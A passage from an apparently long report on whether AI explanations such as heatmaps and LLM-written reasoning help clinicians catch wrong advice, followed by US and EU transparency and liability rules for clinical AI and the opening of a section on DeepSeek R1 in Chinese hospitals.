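One reason for hospitals to require explanations is that they should help doctors notice when the tool is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of clinicians the same AI advice and adding explanations for only one group. Some of the advice has to be wrong, because an explanation that merely makes people agree with the tool will look helpful whenever the tool is right. In one of the radiology simulations described earlier, heatmaps seemed to reduce automation bias, but in another they changed nothing.

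### A biased model, with and without heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the larger tests. Between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist, the researchers surveyed physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to keep the body supplied with oxygen. For each case, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) was to be the cause.

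Two cases had no AI advice and served as a baseline. Six came with a model's estimates, three from a sound model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, and 231 saw only the estimates.

Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one crudely biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps could highlight something as irrelevant as low bone density, which gave doctors who took them seriously a good reason to reject the advice.

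| Advice | Change from baseline | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% |
| Sound model | +2.9 points | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | 63.9% |

Clinicians lost about 11 points when they used the biased model, and heatmaps recovered about 2 of them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so even at its upper end clinicians would do worse than with no AI.

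The clinicians were answering an online survey, with no patient to examine or colleague to ask, and half of the AI advice they saw came from a model built to mislead. Few hospitals would keep using such a misleading tool. The result also applies to only one type of explanation, and Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that much work remained to develop better ones.

### What a heatmap leaves out

In the simplest kind of saliency map, the brightness of pixel *j* is

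$$M_j = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

where *f(x)* is the model's score for the image *x*. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot.

A model might score an X-ray of an elderly woman's hip as probably fractured and produce a heat map that highlights the neck of the thigh bone, where a doctor would look first. Even if the bone is broken there, the model may have responded to something other than the break, such as thin, porous bone, which is common in people who break a hip, or the grainy texture of images from a portable scanner, which staff use for patients who can't stand. All of these appear in the same patch of pixels, so the map could look the same whichever one raised the score. A patient with thin bone and no fracture might then get a high score and an equally convincing map.

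*Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a hip fracture model can look explainable while features unrelated to the fracture drive its output. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) write in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that saliency maps show where a model focused but not what it focused on. They also cite research in which many saliency methods produced maps that did not depend on the model they were meant to explain.

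### Four experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have tried explanations with more content.

- Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists 16 close-up images of melanomas and harmless moles. The explanations named features that dermatologists themselves look for and marked them on the image.
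- Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images from the model's training data.
- Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.
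- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases. Some had no AI. The rest had advice from GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

| Experiment | No AI | AI without explanation | AI with explanation | Effect of the explanation |
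|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, accuracy | – | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 points better |
| Nicolson and colleagues, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 1.4 days better, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, gain in accuracy (written explanation) | 11.5% correct | +25.8 points | +17.7 points | 8.1 points worse, not significant |
| Spitzer and colleagues, gain in accuracy (step-by-step) | baseline | +5.0 points | +12.2 points | 7.2 points better |

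In the three experiments that included a comparison with clinicians working alone, most or much of the benefit came from the AI's answer. The exception is the radiology experiment, where the diagnosis alone gave no significant improvement but the step-by-step argument did.

The dermatologists' average gain was small, less than half an image out of 16. They also saw the same images again in the phase with explanations, so some may have done better because it was their second attempt. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

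Responses to explanations also varied widely in the ultrasound experiment. With explanations added, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent of images, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved, but the pattern is weak because there were only ten participants. One wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Average trust in the model did not rise, although hospitals often expect explanations to raise it.

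### Did the explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

Spitzer and colleagues report the best result for explanations, which they attribute to radiologists being better able to judge whether the advice was right. Their figures support only part of this, because the explanations made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice but did not measurably help them reject wrong advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument accepted it 91 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 to 90 percent for those who saw only the diagnosis. When it was wrong, the acceptance rates were 30 percent and 25 to 31 percent, respectively.

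When the first suggestion on the list of five diagnoses was wrong, radiologists still accepted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete even when it isn't, so doctors stop looking for diagnoses that aren't on it. This makes design harder, because doctors are trained to list the alternatives.

Some of the step-by-step format's advantage came from GPT-4's own accuracy, since it got 16 of the 20 cases right when it had to reason step by step and 15 when it did not. The advantage over showing the diagnosis alone was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. GPT-4 on its own did better than every group of radiologists, including those it was helping.

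In the skin experiment, wrong AI advice hardly lowered the primary care doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. This is weak evidence that they resisted the advice. Without AI, they had put the correct condition first only 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Xu and colleagues have better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong advice. On the same task, 320 medical students were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was right.

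The written explanations helped the doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy much better than when they worked without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). A doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can refer the patient to a specialist, although the experiment did not allow referrals.

### When an explanation only persuades

Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and a written explanation lowered it by 21.1. Good and bad advice both persuaded people, and so did even the explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

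The written explanation still came out ahead on average, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. If *p* is the share of images the AI gets right, the net effect of adding the explanation is

$$4.8\,p - 6.5\,(1-p)$$

where 4.8 is the extra gain when the AI is right (13.4 − 8.6) and 6.5 is the extra loss when it is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). At 10 out of 12 this gives +2.9 points. It reaches zero when the AI is right about 58 percent of the time, assuming that people would rely on a worse AI just as much. So an explanation that teaches people nothing about when to doubt the tool can raise average accuracy with any reasonably good model. A hospital reading a vendor's study would need separate results for the cases the AI got wrong.

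The timing of the advice also mattered. When primary care doctors saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. This supports the English trusts' rule that staff read the image first. But final accuracy was the same in either order, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped only doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis.

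Experiments elsewhere have also had mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Good explanations were one of the factors that helped, but clinicians still relied too much on the AI in three of those 11 studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

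### Should hospitals ask for validation instead?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations were the wrong thing for hospitals to ask for. A person has to interpret an explanation such as a heatmap, and people tend to assume that the model used the highlighted area for the same reason they would have. The doctor then feels reassured about one patient's diagnosis without any new evidence that it is correct. The researchers accepted that explanations could help developers look for faults across many cases. For safety at the bedside, they preferred thorough testing on the developer's own data and elsewhere, which they called "a more direct means" to the goals people associate with explanation (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues). They warned against making explanations a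 condition of clinical use.

Jabbour's result two years later and Michigan's test of the first Epic sepsis model both fit this argument well. Ghassemi is also the last author of the skin experiment. But the argument depends on somebody doing the testing, and many hospitals have nobody who can.

The asthma rule from Pittsburgh is a harder case for those who favor validation. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) opens with a doctor who is offered such a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit. Testing the model on more hospital records would not have exposed the flaw, because those records would have contained the same misleading pattern and the model would have had a good AUC. Finding the flaw required reading the rule or running a trial in which patients went home on the model's advice.

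But the people who spotted the asthma rule were researchers with time to study the whole model. Ghassemi and her co-authors accepted that kind of use. The case gives a hospital good reason to have someone inspect a model before it goes live, but much weaker reason to want an explanation beside every alert.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, defend explanations for the doctor as well. The three ethicists, from Singapore and Oxford, concede that testing can show whether an opaque model is accurate and fair, but they worry about cases where a doctor disagrees with it. Suppose she favours one treatment and a highly accurate model recommends another. If she keeps to her own judgement, she knowingly takes the option more likely to be wrong. If she defers, she abandons her judgement without learning what was wrong with it, and she can't properly account for the decision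 to anyone else.

With a transparent model, a doctor could look at the reasons for a recommendation. In one example from Lim and colleagues, the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, and when the doctor looks into this she finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind because of it and will remember it for the next patient. In other cases she might see that the model's reason is wrong and overrule the model. Lim and colleagues think that checking the model's reasons would also help doctors keep their skills.

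They claim only that the argument gives hospitals one reason to prefer transparent models, and that greater accuracy in an opaque model could outweigh it. The argument covers only models that people can read and post hoc explanations that closely match the model, and they admit that such explanations may not be possible for the most capable models.

They also consider the objection that explanations can be true but useless. If a model recommends palliative care partly because the patient plays badminton, neither doctor nor patient can do much with the information. They propose better design and training, and they take Jabbour's result as a sign that clinicians did not understand what the heatmaps implied. That may be right, but it is a prediction about explanations that the experiment did not test. The doctors who saw bones highlighted as evidence of pneumonia already had a reason they could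 have engaged with.

Lim and colleagues are most persuasive about one substitute for explanation, in which a hospital has an LLM write a plausible justification for whatever another model recommends. They compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions, good and bad. The skin experiment used roughly this arrangement. One model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images, wrote the reasons for it. The reasons persuaded members of the public, but doctors gained less from them than from the prediction alone, though the difference could have been due to chance.

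### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians still favour explanations when asked in general terms, as they did in MYCIN's day. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79 percent of acute care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, and 47 percent agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians a prototype that warned of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and listed the three main factors behind each warning. Two methods produced different lists for the same patient. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, which the second method left out.

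The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much. They said they would assess the patient either way and cared more about the warning's accuracy. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Participants thought explanations mattered most for complicated patients and for junior staff. They wanted explanations to be short and optional, and to include trends in breathing or blood pressure over several hours, the patient's history and how certain the model was.

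Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help to establish trust in a new tool and matter less as clinicians get used to it. This agrees with the interviews at Johns Hopkins, where clinicians who had used TREWS for months had little interest in its logic. The Australian evidence is weaker. The researchers interviewed each of the 14 clinicians once, and none had used an AI-driven tool of this kind, so they were predicting how their trust would develop. Every warning in the scenarios was also correct, so the clinicians never had to use an explanation to detect a false one, a task at which explanations did badly in the experiments.

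For *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), Röber, Goedhart and Birbil interviewed eleven Dutch clinicians, who looked at sample explanations. The clinicians wanted background information about the model as well as reasons for its predictions. Some found lists of feature scores hard to believe because they were so simple. The interviewees also worried about taking responsibility for decisions made with AI, even if they trusted it.

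*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) revisits interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts thought users needed technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know when an output applied to their patients, how it fitted into their work and what action should follow. Documentation and training could provide much of this, but a list of influential inputs would provide very little.

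The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions. Like the German radiologist in the CAIDX study, they relied on others to establish that a tool was safe. But they also said they had little legal or organizational support when an output was uncertain or wrong.

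## US and European rules on transparency, and who is liable

The Dutch clinicians who left accountability to institutions were relying partly on regulators. But American and European law mostly requires vendors to document their models, and seldom requires anyone to tell a clinician or a patient why a model gave a particular output.

A vendor meets a duty to document by writing one description of the model for everyone who uses it. A duty to explain applies to each patient separately, and only a system that can give reasons can meet it. A model can be documented very thoroughly and still give no reasons, like the one described in Duke's Model Facts sheet.

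Regulators have also used the terms loosely. In 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the US agency that certifies record software, used "explainability" to mean that developers can describe in plain language how their models are intended to be used, which is a form of documentation. The California Department of Justice (2026) notes this usage in a letter to the federal government.

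| Rule | Who must act | Who gets the information | What they get | Reasons for a single output? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device rules | Software maker, if it wants the exemption | Clinician | The basis of each recommendation | Yes | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| US record software rule (HTI-1) | Record vendor | Users the hospital chooses | 31 facts about the model | No | Ends December 28, 2026 |
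| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, usually the vendor | Hospital | Instructions on accuracy, limits and oversight | Only where the system can supply them | August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Staff who oversee the tool | Means to interpret and override it | Not necessarily | August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Mainly its own staff | Supervision, monitoring and logs | No | August 2028 for medical devices |
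| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Of the decision, not the model | Does not reach most medical devices |

### The American exemption for advice that clinicians can check

The closest thing in US law to a demand for explanation is a condition that software makers can choose to meet. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The law firms behind Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) summarize the conditions. The software must meet all four:

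- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend them to be what the professional primarily relies on.

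Under the condition about images, every radiology tool described so far is a device, however good its explanations are. This law therefore gives vendors of these tools no incentive to add explanations. They have to show the FDA evidence that the product is safe and effective, and hundreds of opaque neural networks have passed that review.

Under the condition about independent review, the maker of software that reads only the patient's record can avoid FDA review by showing clinicians the basis of the software's advice. If the maker keeps that basis hidden, it must submit evidence to the FDA. Congress in effect let an explanation that clinicians can check substitute for a regulator's review.

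The FDA's 2022 guidance took a strict view of which clinical decision support software could avoid regulation as a device. It asked makers to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and to show which patient information the software had used and which was missing. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, it classed software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Use in urgent decisions also counted toward classing software as a device, and the guidance gave a sepsis alert as an example. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute.

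The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026. Where only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to pursue the maker, although the software may still legally be a device. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the FDA has not accepted that such software qualifies for the exemption and could change its position. The agency did not define "clinically appropriate", and according to the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

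Since the revision, the FDA's concerns about automation bias and urgent decisions also fall mainly under the condition about independent review, instead of the condition about recommendations. This is more sensible, because a clinician with two minutes to act cannot review much, whatever the screen shows. But in at least one passage, the FDA still treats support for urgent decisions as failing the condition about recommendations. This may be an oversight, according to the National Law Review. A company with a new sepsis alert may therefore qualify for the exemption but cannot count on it.

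The review condition is hard to apply to the earlier sepsis systems. Epic's first model was simple enough to check term by term, but the formula went to administrators rather than nurses. The stars in TREWS showed clinicians only part of the basis for its output.

A bigger weakness is that the condition concerns what the maker intends. A company can honestly intend doctors to check the basis for the advice, and the doctors may still follow it without checking. In the experiment with biased X-ray models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did hardly any better than those who saw none. An explanation can therefore satisfy the law without leading doctors to check the advice as Congress expected.

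### What HTI-1 made record vendors disclose

HTI-1, a rule that ONC published in January 2024, applied to makers of certified health record software. Certification is voluntary, but the rule reached nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals in the US because they use certified products. From January 2025, software that came with a predictive tool such as a sepsis alert had to give users 31 "source attributes", as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. People came to call this information a model card or a nutrition label. Vendors also had to apply risk management to the tools.

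None of the 31 attributes explains why a tool produced a particular output. A vendor could comply fully without publishing a formula, even if nobody could interpret the model. The list required vendors to disclose whether a tool used characteristics such as race, sex and date of birth, but not to name every input. Epic could have met the requirements for the first sepsis model without mentioning antibiotics, the input that caused much of the trouble. However, Epic would have had to describe any external validation, and almost none existed in 2018.

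Each hospital decided which of its users could see the attributes. ONC (2024) said in its official explainer that vendors could limit access to a select group of users if their customers wanted this. So a nurse who had never seen a model card may have worked at a hospital that showed the cards only to its AI committee.

### HTI-5 is final

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would remove these requirements. It released the final rule on October 26, 2026 and published it two days later. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditors, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026. In early December, the duty to disclose still formally applies and will for about three more weeks.

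ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule still abolishes model cards, as ONC had proposed, and it also ends vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

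Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals to discriminate against patients, and the regulations under it require them to make reasonable efforts to find out which decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics. The California Department of Justice argues that hospitals will find this much harder without model cards. The objection is a good one, because the federal government still requires hospitals to look for this information but no longer requires vendors to provide it.

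Reviews of the subject are already out of date. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) list the HTI-1 disclosures as one of the main parts of federal oversight in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, which was published twelve days before ONC released the final rule. They also report that US states have added their own laws, with California among the strictest on telling patients about AI.

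### Did anyone read the model cards?

ONC gave four reasons for its proposal: clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, the expected benefits have not appeared, rival technology companies outside the programme do not have the same duty, and the burden holds back innovation. The California letter quotes these reasons and disputes them.

ONC wrote that no public evidence indicated that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. This is weak evidence that nobody used them, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, and a record of who opened a card would be in a hospital's own system, where researchers rarely look. Hospitals could also reserve the cards for a committee, so doctors' habits are a poor test of their usefulness. According to Nonalgorithmic, most of the public comments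 opposed the removal, and some also said that the cards are for governance, procurement and safety teams.

The case for the cards also has a gap, because California's evidence shows that hospitals want information but not that reading a card helped any of them choose better. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many hospitals told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased, and that vendors withheld important details as proprietary. The letter also cites a survey by CHAI, the coalition that co-wrote the Joint Commission's guidance, in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. A high figure was likely, since CHAI's members had joined a group devoted to responsible AI and CHAI promotes its own model card.

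The cost is uncertain as well. The government puts the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, which is the present value of saving $108.1 million every year for ever, discounted at 7 percent:

$$\frac{\$108.1\ \text{million}}{0.07} \approx \$1.54\ \text{billion}$$

This covers the whole rule, including the 14 removed criteria, so the cost of the model cards can't be separated out. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic health records, welcomed the final rule in general terms without singling out model cards.

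Neither side has measured whether hospitals with good documentation pick better tools. On the available evidence, the argument that clinicians do not read the cards is a reason to stop showing them at the bedside, but little reason to stop writing them. The cards were also of limited use, since Michigan found the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model by testing it, not by reading the vendor's information sheet. A card's reliability depends on the company that fills it in, and the California letter mentions a developer that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products.

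Records of how a tool performs in use can reveal things that a model card describing its training data cannot. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers overturned no approvals, they approved about 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The approval rates are public because an advocacy group sued for the records.

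From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. A large health system can insist on this, but a small hospital that takes whatever its record vendor supplies has much less bargaining power, so it probably loses the most from the change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, and which one applies to a hospital's system determines whether a patient can demand an explanation.

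An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. First, it can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent check under certain EU laws, including the law on medical devices. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs that check, so most clinical AI is high-risk for this reason. Second, it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The list includes a few medical uses, notably triaging emergency patients.

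Article 13 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, usually the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups of patients and arrangements for human oversight. Most of this is documentation, but the instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A vendor whose model doesn't explain its output can argue that this requirement doesn't apply.

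The general requirement that users be able to interpret the output is harder to argue around, though lawyers disagree about how much it demands. A strict reading would require feature attributions or a readable model, while a loose one would let a hospital interpret a score of 37 by knowing what share of patients with that score turn out to have sepsis. The loose reading fits the rest of the article better, because nearly everything it lists concerns the system as a whole.

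Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help them.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to follow the system's instructions for use, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At Duke, the rapid response nurses had the training but no authority to diagnose sepsis, so a European hospital copying the arrangement would need to name the physicians as overseers or give the nurses more authority than Duke did.

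Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whose cancer a diagnostic tool missed would normally have no claim to an explanation under Article 86, because the tool is high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III. Annex III does include emergency triage, so a patient whom a triage system gave low priority in an emergency department might have a claim. It is unclear whether a sepsis alert in the same department counts as triage.

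European data protection law fills little of the gap, because its right to an explanation covers decisions that a computer makes alone, and hospitals rarely let software do that. People subject to such decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that this means an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that disclosing the algorithm alone is not enough. In an earlier case about credit scores, the court treated a score as the decision when a lender drew strongly on it, so the rule may sometimes apply to a hospital even when a doctor signs off.

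### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

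A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool in December 2026 therefore can't rely on Article 13 yet. It can rely only on existing medical device law, which requires clinical evidence and instructions for use but has no specific requirement to explain outputs. Systems on the market before the new dates generally come under the Act only if their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

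The duties may become weaker for hospitals before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. The Commission could instead write similar requirements into device law. This would address device makers' complaint that they had to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules, but hospitals would have to wait longer to learn what obligations vendors have to them.

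Britain has no equivalent of Article 13. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works through regulatory problems with the makers of a few AI products before settling on rules. Explainability was one of the problems in the pilot, which began in 2024. The findings can shape later guidance but place no duty on vendors or hospitals.

### What mock jurors made of doctors who used AI

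Disclosure rules do not settle who is liable when a patient is harmed. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. It argues that responsibility for clinical AI is often poorly allocated across all four, which does not mean that there is no law.

In the US, an injured patient usually sues the doctor and the hospital for negligence, and has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard. Court decisions about AI are scarce, so Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools*, had to reason largely from cases about ordinary software. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that doctors were safest if they used AI only to confirm the standard treatment, because a doctor who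 followed unusual advice and caused harm would be exposed to liability. On that view, liability would discourage hospitals from using AI in the cases where it adds something to standard care.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how the public judges doctors who accept or reject AI advice. They gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was later harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar advantage over those who accepted it. Following non-standard AI advice may therefore carry less legal risk than scholars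 had expected.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the abnormality, compared with 50 percent when the AI had missed it too. The gap was in the same direction but smaller in the lung cancer case. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

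That last result means documentation can help defend doctors in court, a use that the argument over model cards has mostly ignored. A doctor who dismissed a sepsis model's alert has a far better defence if the hospital can prove that 88 percent of the model's alerts are false, as at Michigan, because otherwise the jury knows only that the doctor ignored a warning.

These experiments tested how laypeople react to a brief scenario. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most claims never reach a jury. Neither experiment varied whether the AI gave reasons. In court, explanations could make a doctor look worse for rejecting a well-argued warning, or better for rejecting an absurd one.

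### The EU's new liability rules for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until then to write it into national law.

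The directive deals with opacity by changing who has to prove what. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Claimants can show this difficulty without explaining how a neural network works. A vendor with an opaque model and poor records is in a worse position than one that can show how its system behaved, so the directive may improve documentation more than Article 13 will before 2028.

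The directive does not make hospitals strictly liable for using a defective tool. Claims against them and their doctors stay under national law, which usually requires fault. However, a hospital can legally become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Retraining a model on local records as the vendor intends probably doesn't count, but a hospital that rewrites a tool, or builds one as Duke did, takes on more risk. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but dropped it in 2025 for lack of agreement.

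### Does uncertain liability change what hospitals buy?

Some interviews support the common claim that uncertainty about liability keeps hospitals from adopting AI. At the large Canadian hospital, for example, staff named the lack of guidance on insurance as a barrier. But naming a barrier does not show that it changed a decision, and MYCIN's history is a reason not to assume that it did. Most American hospitals have also adopted generative AI with almost no case law to reassure them.

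There is better evidence on how clinicians use a tool once they have it. Some radiology staff in England and Brisbane felt they had to respond to doubtful marks because they might be held responsible for ignoring them. The verdicts on the radiologists suggest this caution is reasonable. The caution gives hospitals a reason to prefer tools with fewer false alarms, although none of these studies followed the purchasing decisions.

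Hospitals can settle some of the uncertainty by contract. Vendors often write terms that push responsibility onto the customer, and Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain over them. A hospital could ask the vendor to cover claims caused by the software's errors and to supply the information that HTI-1 required, again with every update. Relying on contracts, like the loss of model cards, favours hospitals with lawyers and bargaining power.

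## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals had less need to bargain with an AI vendor in early 2025 because the most talked-about model in the country was free to download. On January 20, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a large language model with open weights, which anyone can run and modify on their own computers. R1 also writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, so a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms can read several paragraphs of argument leading up to a diagnosis.

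Anyone can download R1's 671 billion parameters, but nobody can follow how they produce an answer. The written reasoning is the only part of the process that a doctor can read. Epic's first sepsis model was nearly the opposite, a simple formula that outsiders could not see.

### How many hospitals installed it, and for what

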